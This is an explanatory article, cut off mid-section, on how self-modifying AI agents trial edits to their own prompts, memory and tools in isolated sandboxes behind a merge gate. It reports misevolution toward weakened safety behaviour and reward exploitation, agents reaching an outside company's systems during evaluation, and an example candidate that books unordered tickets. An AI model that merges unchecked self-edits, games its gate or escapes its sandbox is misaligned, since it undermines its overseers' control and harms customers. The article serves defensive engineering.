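# How self-modifying AI agents test changes to themselves in a sandbox before merging them

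## What a self-modifying agent changes, and how a trial works

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It reads a request, picks a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and repeats the process until it finishes or gives up. Some agents also edit the files that steer this process. After a mistake, such an agent may add a line to its instructions, store a note for later, or rewrite one of its tools, and the edit affects every later task that loads the file. A sandbox trial tests whether the edit is a good idea before it takes effect. The agent applies the edit to an isolated copy of itself, whose changes cannot reach the live system, and runs the copy on tasks like the ones it normally handles. The edit is merged into the live files only if it passes.

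### A fixed model and its changing files

A self-modifying agent can leave its language model unchanged. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and Σ is the scaffold around the model: its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent's next action depends on θ, Σ and the working state of the current task, which usually disappears when the task ends. Changing Σ therefore makes the agent act differently even when θ stays the same. Such changes are also faster than retraining and easier to reverse, though their effects depend more on context.

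Many engineers now call the scaffold a harness. The parts that matter here are its persistent artifacts, the files or stored records that outlive one task and shape the agent's later behaviour. Zhang and Qu (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, compare them to a hard drive. At each step the system selects the artifacts that seem relevant to the current request and copies them, often in shortened form, into the text the model reads before it acts. An edited instruction has no effect until the system loads it, and its effect then depends on what else is loaded with it. This is a good reason to run the whole agent in a trial, since a reviewer who reads only the edited line cannot see what else the system will load.

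Adding very little text can have a large effect. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 900,000 trials, varying the model, the harness, the computing budget and the skill (a reusable written procedure) one at a time. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with a minimal harness, an 18-word skill that asked for the shortest answer in the supplied text raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 66.2 points. The same skill added 2.2 points under a harness that already imposed an answer format and reported errors back to the model. Even without the skill, 96.1% of the model's responses contained a correct answer, but in full sentences, which the scoring rejected.

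A different skill, which an optimiser had tuned on Qwen3.5-9B, lowered the stronger GPT-5.6-sol's score from 62.0% to 13.6% on questions that combine several facts. When the stronger model followed the skill, it filled its answer field with a worksheet. Whether an edit helps therefore depends on the model and harness, and a trial on a cheaper model than the live agent uses may give the wrong result about whether to keep the edit.

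### Incumbent, candidate, proposer and gate

Suppose a travel agency's booking agent follows a written rule that it must list the details and ask the customer to confirm before it books anything. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has a similar rule in its airline policy, which requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit yes.

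A customer asks for a seat on the 9:40 to Lisbon and is annoyed when the agent asks for confirmation. The agent drafts a new rule to skip the confirmation question when the customer has already named the flight. The agent's current files, including the old rule, are the incumbent, and the same files with this one change are the candidate. The proposer is the part of the system that writes the change, here the booking agent itself, and the gate is the rule or program that decides whether to merge it. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the gate's decision in one line of notation: the agent's next configuration is the candidate if the gate accepts it, and the current configuration if it does not.

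The candidate is plainly better for the annoyed customer. But the next customer may also name a flight without ordering anything, for example by asking what the 9:40 to Lisbon costs with a suitcase.

### How a good fix becomes a bad rule

The proposer wrote a rule for all conversations after seeing only one. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) treats this as a form of overfitting, in which a learner fits its few examples too closely. An edit is based on a handful of recent runs but affects tasks long afterwards. Even a short edit can cause a regression, meaning a case that the incumbent handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong.

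Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured how often fixes for failed tasks carry over to new ones. They kept the models fixed and gave each agent a stream of tasks that its model had failed all three times it tried. The agents could learn only from failed attempts, with no outside feedback on what had gone wrong. Depending on the method, they edited their memory, their skills or their harness. After each edit, the researchers retried the failed tasks that had prompted it, and they periodically scored the agent on a separate set of unseen tasks. The edits fixed some of the original failures, but gains on the unseen tasks were small, and some agents got worse as they gained experience.

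When the researchers read the edits by hand, they found one recurring error that closely fits the booking rule. The written lesson leaves out a condition that was in the observation. For example, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". Depending on the model, method and environment, between 19.5% and 35.1% of the reviewed edits had lost a condition or were stated with more certainty than the evidence supported.

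Confirming that a lesson is true does not show that it helps. The researchers also ran agents with only the lessons that a person had verified as correct. Recovery on the original tasks improved modestly in all five setups, but in four of them the final score on unseen tasks was no better than with no lessons.

These conditions were deliberately harsh, and transfer improved substantially when Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from successful runs. A booking agent that succeeds most days would have better material to learn from, but its own errors would still feed back into its evidence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule shapes later runs and the agent then draws lessons from those runs, so the fault can enter memory again in different words.

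One remedy is to write fewer rules. In an experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could keep, delete or condense their records of past episodes mostly kept them, and they outperformed agents that had to condense. But an agent that never turns episodes into rules loses much of the benefit of learning, and any rule an agent does draft still has to be checked before it goes into the live file.

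### From proof to test

Researchers wanted such a check before language models existed. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its problem-solving heuristics as code that the program could alter and test, although Ren and colleagues recount that it relied heavily on its user to prune the bad ones. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and co-workers automated the pruning with the success-story algorithm, which from time to time reviewed the learner's history and undid self-modifications that had not been followed by a higher rate of reward.

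*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) then set a far stricter standard. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. The searcher goes through pairs of possible rewrites and proofs, and executes a rewrite only when it has proved that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

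The value of leaving the program as it is includes the possibility that the searcher, which keeps running, may find something better later. A proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the program as it is therefore also shows that it is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber can call an accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

He acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A realistic machine must also pass over improvements whose proofs would take too long. For a booking agent, nobody can even write down the axioms a proof would start from, since they would have to settle how customers phrase requests and what a language model will do when one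 sentence of its instructions changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore drop the proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and test each change on coding benchmarks.

The shift from proof to test was partly a return to the approach of the 1990s, and it brings back a difficulty that had made proofs attractive. Schmidhuber points out that if success means reward over a whole lifetime, testing one program directly uses up that lifetime and leaves no time to test another. Replaying tasks in a copy avoids this problem. The incumbent and the candidate can both handle the same request, and no customer receives the worse result. But the test covers only the requests that somebody chose to replay, whereas a proof would have covered everything the axioms describe.

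### The Sandbox Mode pattern

Zhang and Qu call this kind of trial Sandbox Mode, a pattern for limiting the damage from a bad change while the system continues to experiment. It is part of a larger design for "loosely structured software", their term for systems of agents that assemble much of their behaviour at runtime from files the system can itself rewrite. In such a system, running the program and changing it become one continuous process.

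To try out a change to its persistent artifacts, the system creates one or more isolated environments. It copies the relevant artifacts into them, along with the write targets, which are the places that the agent's actions change. It then runs comparable tasks or replay tasks (earlier or representative tasks that the system runs again) in these environments and, where feasible, compares the old and new versions side by side. It merges only the changes that remain safe and consistently helpful, and discards the rest.

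A companion pattern, the Evolver, supplies the changes. It monitors completed tasks, interaction records and user feedback, and proposes specific edits. Each edit is a patch that a person or program can review. It comes with a hypothesis about which behaviour it should change and a rollback chain, a record that lets the system return to earlier versions. The hypothesis is useful for testing because it records a prediction before the results come in. Zhang and Qu also sketch a more ambitious Evolver that makes many small mutations of an agent, replays tasks on each, keeps the best performers and writes the lessons from them into the files, perhaps during idle hours.

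In this design the Evolver both proposes edits and decides whether to merge them. If it misreads a customer's complaint when it writes a rule, it could well misread the replay results in the same way.

These patterns guard against what Zhang and Qu call evolutionary entropy, where after many self-made edits nobody can tell which ones helped or what else they affected. They list three signs. A system can fail to retain the methods it discovers. It can be too active, so that its behaviour swings back and forth and its files fill with clutter. Or its edits can drift away from what people want, because each was a small success by some local measure. A gate's strictness gives some control over the first two. Drift is harder to control, since a gate that counts messages per booking will merge every rule that removes a question. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that such drift is common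 even in agents built on leading models. The results include weakened safety behaviour, exploitation of flawed reward signals after deployment, and insecure tools. Its evidence includes agents that retrain their models as well as agents that only edit files.

Zhang and Qu treat the boundary between temporary and persistent as relative to a time scale. A stored note may be permanent for one day's work but temporary for a week-long redesign. If the booking agency relaxes a rule for a holiday sale, the change is persistent for every customer that week but temporary for the agency's general policy. A merge therefore always goes into a particular layer, and the evidence that justifies a change for a week may be too weak to justify it permanently. Because the boundary is relative, Zhang and Qu also suggest placing sandboxes inside sandboxes.

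All of this is a proposal, and the paper's experiments test other parts of the design. The main experiment tested two mechanisms for finding relevant files, which together raised the share of code-search queries with the right snippet among the top five results from 0.70 to 0.84. The second ran an automated research workflow for ten rounds, in which the system generated 23 skills and an AI reviewer scored the output. Neither experiment compares systems with and without Sandbox Mode or counts how many merged changes later proved harmful, so evidence that gated trials work has to come from other systems. The paper also sets no numerical threshold for "consistently helpful" and no test for "safe".

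### One trial of the booking rule

For the booking agent, the loop begins with a patch that contains the new rule, the old text in case the change has to be undone, and the hypothesis that customers who have named a flight will reach the correct booking in fewer messages. The system then builds the sandbox by copying the instruction file and the agent's stored notes. So that the trial doesn't buy real tickets, it also replaces the systems the agent writes to with a duplicate of the booking database, a dummy payment service, and an outbox that sends nothing.

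Both versions now handle the same requests. Suppose the results look like this.

| Replayed request | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer orders a seat on the 9:40 to Lisbon | Asks, then books correctly | Books correctly, one exchange sooner |
| Customer asks what the 9:40 costs with a suitcase | Quotes the price | Books a ticket that nobody ordered |
| Customer orders the 9:40, but the fare has risen since the search | States the new fare; customer declines | Books at the higher fare |
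| Customer wants to reach Lisbon on Friday and names no flight | Offers flights, asks, then books | Does the same |

The hypothesis holds for the kind of request that inspired it and fails for two others. With only the top row in the replay set, the candidate would have passed, and a proposer that picks its own test cases is quite likely to pick that row, since it comes from the complaint. With all four, a gate that demands safe and consistently helpful changes has to refuse. (A real trial would need more requests and repeated runs, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time, and a statistical test to separate a true difference from luck.)

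The system discards the sandbox, and the live agent still asks for confirmation. The proposer may try again with a narrower rule, such as one that skips the question only when the customer has clearly ordered the flight and has already seen the current fare. This counts as a new candidate, with its own patch and trial. If it passes, the gate merges it and it becomes the incumbent, so the next proposal has to beat an agent that asks fewer questions.

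## The isolated copy

In the booking trial, the candidate bought a ticket that nobody had ordered, but no customer was charged because the payment service was a dummy. A sandbox gives this protection only for the resources its builder has copied, replaced or blocked. For an agent, those resources need to include much more than the files that a candidate edits.

### What to copy and what to cut off

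| Part of the system | In the booking agent | In the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact files | Instructions, skills, tool code | A copy, with the candidate's patch applied |
| Memory stores and other write targets | Notes on past customers, booking database | A copy that receives everything the trial writes |
| Running processes | The agent program and whatever it has loaded into memory | A clone, or a fresh start from the copied files |
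| Credentials | Airline login, payment key | None, or test credentials that work only on stand-ins |
| Network access | Connections to the airline, the payment company and the mail server | Blocked, except for a short list of addresses |
| Outside services | Reservations, payments, email | Stand-ins |

The short list of addresses usually has to include the language model, since most agents call it over the network.

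Running processes are easy to forget because they don't appear in any folder. Suppose the booking agent loads an index of its notes when it starts. If the sandbox restores the notes to an earlier state but leaves the program running, the index will list notes that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) also describes the reverse fault, where a restored program works on files that have changed since it last read them. The DeltaBox sandbox therefore saves files and processes together.

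An exact copy of the agent makes the sandbox less safe if it includes credentials. If the agent's settings file contains the live payment key, the copy can charge real cards. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into tiers of permission. The agent may read files and logs, and it may edit and run code inside an isolated workspace. Network access, credentials and commands such as publishing a package require a person's approval because they can have consequences outside the sandbox. A trial that replays hundreds of requests cannot practically stop for approval each time, so it is simpler to give the sandbox no live credentials.

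### Separation and containment

Engineers build sandboxes for state separation and containment, and a sandbox that provides one may fail at the other. State separation prevents a trial from writing to the live system's files and records. Containment stops a program that may do harm from reaching the host machine or anyone else's systems.

Copying the agent's files into a separate folder keeps the candidate's notes apart from the live agent's, but does little to contain the candidate. A badly rewritten tool can still delete files elsewhere on the machine. A locked-down container may block every route to the machine and the internet but still have the live memory store attached, because the agent needs its memories to work. The candidate then has access to the notes that every live conversation reads.

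Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TimeTravelContainer* that most agent sandboxes put security first and offer little support for cloning a running session or returning it to an earlier state. A trial of a self-written change must always be kept separate from the live agent, or the trial itself will change that agent. It must also be contained, because nobody knows yet what the changed agent will attempt. Editing a single instruction can lead the agent to use its existing tools in new ways.

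*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached a real outside company's systems while under evaluation in July 2026. Isolation therefore has to be verified. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a taxonomy and measurement framework, lists evidence that a sandbox should produce for reviewers, including an architecture diagram, the network and access policy, and records of tests on the interlocks, which are the mechanisms that should block forbidden actions. For the booking agent, such a test could be a small program that runs inside the sandbox before any trial and tries to write a marked note to the live memory store and send an email to the agency's own address. If either one arrives, the sandbox isn't ready.

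### Copy-on-write

Copying everything for each trial is slow and mostly wasted effort. Dong and colleagues measured a coding agent searching for repairs and found that an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of its files. Copy-on-write avoids the waste by copying data only when it is about to change.

Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes how Linux does this for files. Applied to the booking agent, it works as follows.

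1. The system treats the agent's existing files as a lower layer that it will only read, and places an empty, writable upper layer on top. The agent sees one ordinary set of folders.
2. When the agent reads its instructions, the system looks in the upper layer first, finds nothing there, and reads the file from the lower layer. It copies nothing.
3. When the agent first opens a file to change it, the system copies that file into the upper layer, and the change goes into the copy. From then on, the copy hides the original.
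4. When the agent deletes a file, the system leaves the original in place and puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer. The whiteout makes the file disappear from the agent's view.
5. To discard the trial, the system removes the upper layer. The original files never changed.

Several sandboxes can share one lower layer as long as each has its own upper layer. This lets the incumbent and the candidate start from the same files and differ only in the patch.

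In an overlay, a file the trial hasn't changed is still the original file, so if the live agent keeps editing the originals, the trial's starting point shifts mid-trial. DeltaBox avoids this by freezing the current writable layer and adding a new one on top for later writes. An ordinary overlay also copies a whole file for a one-line edit. Dong and colleagues use an underlying filesystem that can share parts of files, so an edit duplicates only the 4-kilobyte blocks it changes.

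A running program's memory can work the same way. When TimeTravelContainer clones a program, it marks every page of memory (a 4-kilobyte block) as read-only in the hardware, and both copies share the pages. The first time one copy tries to write to a page, the processor raises a fault. TimeTravelContainer then duplicates the page and lets the write proceed on the duplicate. Later writes to the duplicate don't raise a fault.

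Sharing memory between copies saves less as the copies diverge. Guo and colleagues ran six copies of a chip-design program, each with the same large design loaded. Sharing cut their total memory use by 72% right after cloning, but by only 34% once every copy had run its checks and made some edits.

### Four ways to clone an agent

Engineers have several tools for making the copy. They differ in speed, and they also differ in what they leave out.

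| Method | Time | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms–10 s to save, 1–10 s to restore | Files inside the container | Running processes, attached volumes, outside services |
| Virtual-machine snapshot (E2B) | 1,072 ms to save, 425 ms to restore | Files and memory of the whole virtual machine | Outside services |
| Virtual-machine snapshot (CubeSandbox) | 840 ms to save, 644 ms to restore | Files and memory of the whole virtual machine | Outside services |
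| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore | Managed files and the agent's processes | Files elsewhere in the virtual machine, its kernel and network proxy, outside services |
| TimeTravelContainer | 1.03 s or 3.01 s to clone, depending on the design | Files, processes, memory and internal network state | Outside services |

The times for Docker, E2B, CubeSandbox and DeltaBox come from Dong and colleagues, who measured the last three on the same coding tasks. Guo and colleagues instead timed how long a chip-design program with several gigabytes in memory took to become usable after cloning. The usual method of saving the session, restarting the program and reloading took 86.5 seconds for the smaller design and 185.7 seconds for the larger one. Because the two groups measured different things, their figures can't be used to tell whether DeltaBox or TimeTravelContainer is faster.

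A container packages a program with its own files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. The command "docker commit" saves a container's file changes as an image from which new containers can start. Like BranchFS, a filesystem that supports nested branches, it doesn't capture running processes. Docker also warns that a commit leaves out data in mounted volumes, which are storage attached from outside the container. A volume is a natural place for an agent's long-term memory because it survives when the container is replaced. If the memory is kept there, a copy of the agent starts without it unless an engineer attaches the same volume, in which case the copy writes to the live agent's memory.

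A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a snapshot can capture nearly everything inside, including a lot that has nothing to do with the agent. After a restore, the machine has to resume before the agent can respond, which took 61% of E2B's restore time. Products and versions differ in what they save. Firecracker, the virtual-machine software that E2B builds on, saves memory in its snapshots and leaves the disk to a separate mechanism. Guo and colleagues describe E2B as saving files without live memory, whereas Dong and colleagues ran a self-hosted version that saves both. An engineer who relies on a snapshot should restore one to check what it saved.

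DeltaBox saves a state while the agent waits for the language model to reply, and the save fits within that wait, so the agent loses no time. It freezes the top file layer and splits off a copy of the agent's process, which stays suspended as a template. It also writes a backup of the process to disk in the background. To restore a state, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the template. If the template is no longer in memory, it uses the backup, which takes 9.29 milliseconds.

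DeltaBox gets much of this speed by running many branches inside one virtual machine. The branches share the machine's kernel, its network proxy and any files outside the folder that DeltaBox manages. If the booking agent's instructions are outside that folder, neither a branch nor a rollback will isolate them. The virtual machine contains the agent, but finer divisions inside it separate the branches from each other.

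TimeTravelContainer clones a whole container while it runs. The standard Unix command for duplicating a process copies only one of its threads, so a copied program with several threads may crash or freeze. Guo and colleagues solve this by building on gVisor, an ordinary program that reproduces the Linux kernel. gVisor holds the container's processes, files and internal connections as data, which TimeTravelContainer can copy. TimeTravelContainer needs no administrator rights, whereas DeltaBox installs a module in its virtual machine's kernel.

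Both teams designed their systems for agents that explore many alternatives and backtrack often. In Dong and colleagues' search tasks, saving and restoring added 64% to 86% to the running time with E2B, compared with 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. Testing a single rule is less demanding. Suppose the agency replays 200 requests with each of the two versions and restores the sandbox before every run. At the measured averages, the 400 restores would take nearly three minutes with E2B and less than a second with DeltaBox. Both times are short compared with 400 conversations with a language model, so the clone's speed matters less for the booking agent than what the clone leaves out.

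### A lesson written into shared memory

Suppose the candidate finishes a replayed booking and, as it does after every task, writes a note: "customers who name a flight want it booked at once". If the sandbox shares the live memory store, the note reaches real conversations even if the gate later rejects the candidate. The incumbent may also read the note and start to behave like the candidate, which would spoil the trial.

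This case can be solved completely because the agency owns the memory store. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect reversible when the system that runs the agent can restore the affected object from a recent snapshot without outside help. The agency can give each version a private writable layer over the existing notes and remove the layer when the run ends. If the store is a database on another server, the agency has to copy the database too, because a file layer on the agent's machine won't capture writes to that server.

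When a candidate passes, its upper layer contains the patch along with every note, log and temporary file that the trial produced, including lessons about customers who were only being replayed. Merging the whole layer would bring in changes that the gate never checked. For branches that explore alternatives, Zhang, Qu and colleagues suggest that the parent agent take back only small changes that it can verify. For the booking rule, that means merging the patch and discarding the rest of the layer.

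### An email to a customer

The candidate books the 9:40 for a customer who only asked about the price, and sends a confirmation to the customer's real email address. Restoring the sandbox removes the message from the agent's records but not from the customer's inbox. Dong and colleagues write that DeltaBox's network proxy keeps communication going across a restore but "undoes nothing remotely".

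The remedy is to stop the email before it leaves. *Atomix* (2026), a system that adds transactions to agents' tool calls, holds back emails, money transfers and physical actions when the agent calls the tool. It tells the agent that the message is queued, the agent carries on, and Atomix sends the message only when the task commits, meaning that its results become final. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design for short programs that run in the cloud, delays only irreversible actions whose result the program doesn't need. This works for a confirmation email, but not for one that asks the customer to choose between two flights. The trial can't continue without an answer, so somebody has to supply a recorded or simulated one.

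Deferred output has to work differently in a sandbox trial. In live work, the system releases a task's queue when the task succeeds. In a replay, the live agent has already answered the customer, so the system should discard the queue even if the candidate passes. An agency that uses the same queue for live work and trials has to make sure that merging the new rule doesn't send out 200 confirmations.

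### A change in a remote database

The candidate's unwanted booking also takes a seat in the airline's reservation system. Here the agent does need a result, because it has to give the customer a reservation number. The agency can't take a snapshot of the airline's computers.

For a trial, the safest remedy is a stub, which accepts the booking request and returns a plausible reply without contacting the airline. The simplest stub returns a fixed answer. A better one keeps its own small database of seats and fares, so a seat the agent has booked shows as taken when the agent checks again.

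Service-side transactions would let the trial use the real system. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept a transaction identifier from the agent's task, pass it on to any other services they call, and reverse all the associated effects on request. It leaves some questions open, such as how long a service should keep a tentative booking when an agent's task runs for hours. With most services today, an agent can only attach an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request, and ask for a separate action that compensates for the first.

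A compensating action reverses an earlier one, as a cancellation reverses a booking. In AtomicFaaS, a program between the agent's code and the outside service records each call in a log before forwarding it, then adds the response when it arrives. Recording the call first ensures that every call that takes effect has a record even after a crash, though some recorded calls may never have taken effect. If the task fails, another program reads the log and issues the reverse call, using details from the response such as the reservation number.

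The log must be kept outside the state that a rollback restores. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that requests a new credential from a service and fails before it records the reply. After the rollback, the agent has no record of the request and makes it again, so the service issues a second credential. The booking agent could buy two seats in the same way.

Compensation also fails in ways that better bookkeeping can't fix. If the connection drops before the airline replies, the agency doesn't know whether there is a booking to cancel. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the outcome stays unknown unless the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a status check or a safe way to repeat the request. It also describes "phantom compensation", in which the system reverses an effect but one of its outside consequences survives. For example, the airline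 may release the cancelled seat after another customer has seen a full flight and gone elsewhere. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's action may also require coordination with what the others have done since.

These weaknesses make compensation a poor choice for routine trials. A live agent that makes an occasional mistake needs a way to cancel bookings, but a trial with 400 runs would deliberately take seats from real customers and then release them. Compensation is better kept as a backup for actions that escape the sandbox. Even that backup is rare, as only 27 of the 435 works coded in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory and state, offer any rollback mechanism.

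### How closely the copy resembles live use

Stubs make a trial safer but less like the work the agent will do after a merge. In the booking trial, the candidate failed one request because the fare had risen since the search. A stub that always returns the saved fare would not have produced that failure. Running both versions against the same stub doesn't correct for this, because the incumbent's confirmation question protects customers from changed fares. A stub with fixed fares hides this advantage and makes the two versions look equal.

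The agency could let both versions look up real fares and send only the bookings to a stub. This brings back the changing prices, but the incumbent and the candidate may then see different fares for the same request, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. A richer stub avoids that problem by giving both versions the same scripted events at the same points, including fare rises, declined cards and slow replies. Someone has to think of those events in advance, so any other surprises can appear only in a forward trial, which puts the candidate into live use.

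The agency can at least measure how far the sandbox departs from live conditions. *AI Sandboxes* lists paired simulation and field records, with the measured differences and their uncertainty, as evidence of how well a sandbox matches deployment. The agency can produce such pairs by running the current booking agent, unchanged, in the sandbox on requests that the same version has already handled live. The agent's files are identical in both settings, so any difference in the results comes from the sandbox or from the model's own variation, and repeated runs help to distinguish the two. If the live agent lost one booking in ten to a changed fare and the sandboxed agent loses none, the fare stub needs work before the agency uses it to judge a candidate.

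## Replay tasks

Even in a faithful sandbox, whether a candidate passes depends on which tasks the agency replays, as it did for the booking rule. A gate can use four kinds of test task, and a good result on each supports a different conclusion.

| Test task | Example for the booking agent | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure that prompted the edit | The annoyed customer's order for the 9:40 | The edit can fix its target | Harm to other requests |
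| Protected case | A price question that the incumbent answers correctly | The edit preserves this behaviour | Harm to anything without a case |
| Representative task | A request drawn at random from last month's log | The likely effect on everyday work | Rare errors, and new kinds of request |
| Held-out task | A request that the agency set aside before the first trial | The gain carries over to unfamiliar requests | More with each use, since later edits respond to the results |

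Edits often fail even on the task that prompted them. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent, the optimiser, rewrote the harness of another agent that fixes software bugs. The optimiser named the failed tasks it expected each edit to fix. Across 18 runs, only about one in ten of those tasks passed the next time.

A task can also pass by luck. If the booking agent mishandles a request only one time in three, an edit that does nothing will appear to fix it two times in three. When the researchers reran validation tasks whose outcome had changed, half of the changes did not recur. VERSE therefore counts a task as fixed only after two passes, and it lets the optimiser first replay a recorded failure to see whether it recurs.

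Protected cases are needed because edits break tasks nearly as often as they fix them. In the same 18 runs, edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that recurred on a rerun. In one configuration, the optimiser tested its drafts only on tasks that the current harness already failed, so its tests could not reveal regressions. Its best harness solved 34.6% of the final test tasks, compared with 39.2% for the same method without any of VERSE's tools. Each figure comes from a single run of the optimiser, so chance may explain part of the gap. Optimisers that could revise their own procedures learned to test for regressions, including an already-solved task in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared with 2 of 89 for optimisers with fixed procedures.

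Failures and protected cases don't show how the candidate will do on ordinary requests. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines what a gate would ideally measure. Let V(A, t) be the average reward that agent A earns on task t over repeated attempts, and let J(A) be the average of V(A, t) over the tasks that users actually bring. The gate should accept the candidate if its J is higher than the incumbent's. A gate can't observe J directly, so it has to estimate it from a limited set of tasks. A random sample of the agency's log gives a fair estimate, but a set built from complaints doesn't. If a quarter of customers ask about prices and almost none of them complain, that set will contain very few price questions, which are the requests that the booking rule breaks.

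Held-out tasks are used to test whether the whole procedure has learned something general. Wang, Ge and colleagues use three separate sets of tasks. The optimiser can read and rerun the 110 training tasks. Results on another 50 validation tasks determine which harness to keep, and the optimiser sees these tasks' identifiers and results but never their content. The main test score comes from 108 tasks that are not used for training or for choosing the harness.

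### Restored environments and recorded results

An agency can replay an old request in two ways. It can restore the same flights, fares and customer records in the sandbox's stand-ins and let the agent handle the request from the beginning, so each tool result fits what the agent has just done. Or it can save the tool results and customer messages from the original conversation and feed them back in order, which takes few resources and needs no working stand-ins.

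*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision an agent makes. Serving every step from the record repeats the original run exactly, without calling the model. But a replay can't test a change to any part it doesn't run. In one of the paper's six recorded incidents, a trading tool treated a sum of about $1,000 as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. A full replay reports the same sale even if an engineer has since added a limit to the tool, because the tool's code never runs.

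Chronicle's remedy is cut-point replay, which serves some steps from the record and runs the others live with the new code. For the trading incident, it serves the model's first reply from the record, then runs the tool and the model's second reply live. Chawla and Koul planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools of all six incidents. Cut-point tests caught 51 of them and full replay caught none. Of the 141 faults that cut-point tests missed, 110 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. The incidents were short and used simulated model replies, so the study shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would work on a live agent.

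A recording of the booking agent stops being valid once the candidate does something that the incumbent didn't. In the recording of the customer whose fare had risen, the incumbent looks up the fare, states it and asks for confirmation, and the customer declines. The candidate also looks up the fare, and the recorded result still applies, but then it books the ticket without asking for confirmation. The recording contains no booking result, because the incumbent never booked. The next saved item is the customer's refusal. If the replay program sends it anyway, the customer appears to turn down a ticket that the candidate has already bought.

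Even the order that the candidate handles well doesn't replay cleanly, because the recording includes a customer's "yes" that the candidate doesn't use. Chronicle would catch this mismatch, since it raises an error when a replay uses a recorded step more or fewer times than the original run did. It doesn't catch steps used in a different sequence if the counts stay the same.

A recording fails at the same point where the trial becomes informative, so several systems combine replay with live execution. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which concerns debugging multi-agent systems, returns a recorded result only if the new call strictly matches the old one. After the change under test, everything runs live, and the system must reset, isolate or restore any external state. *AgentRewind* (2026) rebuilds a run up to a given step from recorded replies and tool results, and restores the agent's files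 to the version saved at that step. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of phone-operating agents, gives the agent a recorded history of earlier steps but omits the recorded screen description, which would show what a different run had seen. The agent reads the live screen instead.

For the booking agent, the live part needs a stand-in for the airline and a simulated customer who can respond to whatever the candidate says. To learn whether the new rule changes the first reply, the agency has to start the live part there. The model's input includes its instructions at every step, so a recorded reply only shows how the incumbent replied under the old rule.

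Live model calls introduce a different problem because companies update the models they host. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, treats running an old prompt again next month as "a new experiment". If the agency compares today's candidate with last month's transcript, it may credit the rule with an improvement that came from the model update. It should therefore run the incumbent again alongside the candidate.

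### Forking an event log

ActiveGraph, the system in Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026), builds the combination of recorded and live steps into the agent itself. It records every goal, rule change, model reply and tool result as an event in an append-only log. The agent's working state is a graph of objects and their relations, which the system can rebuild at any time by replaying the log from the start. The system stores each model reply under a fingerprint of the full request. When a replay produces the same request, the system reuses the saved reply instead of calling the model again.

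This makes it cheap to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different.

1. The system copies the log up to a chosen event.
2. It rebuilds the agent's state at that point from the saved replies and tool results.
3. It applies the change and runs the agent live from there, with a log of its own.
4. It compares the two final graphs and lists the objects, relations and edits that differ.

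If the change comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the new branch only has to run the steps from 150 onwards. Nakajima proposes that a self-improving agent could test each change to its own rules this way, but he doesn't build or measure such an agent. In his worked example, the system researches three sample companies and produces 671 events, including 103 model calls that it answers from saved responses. The example shows that replay is exact, but not that comparing branches would identify good changes.

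The choice of event matters a lot for the booking rule. Nakajima's loop branches where the agent proposes the change, so it tests the rule on whatever comes next. To retest the complaint, the agency would have to branch earlier, just after the customer's order. The list of differences then shows that one branch contains a booking and the other a question, but somebody still has to decide which is better. Some differences may be random, and a third branch with no change would show how much random variation to expect. Each branch still needs a sandbox because its live steps call real tools.

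### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures a gate that uses protected cases. The agent writes its own rules in plain language, and a separate program decides which ones to keep. The agent can read its notices, past runs and rules, but none of its tools can edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored replay cases or the record of promotions. The design assumes that the agent doesn't try to get around these limits.

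A rule goes through four stages.

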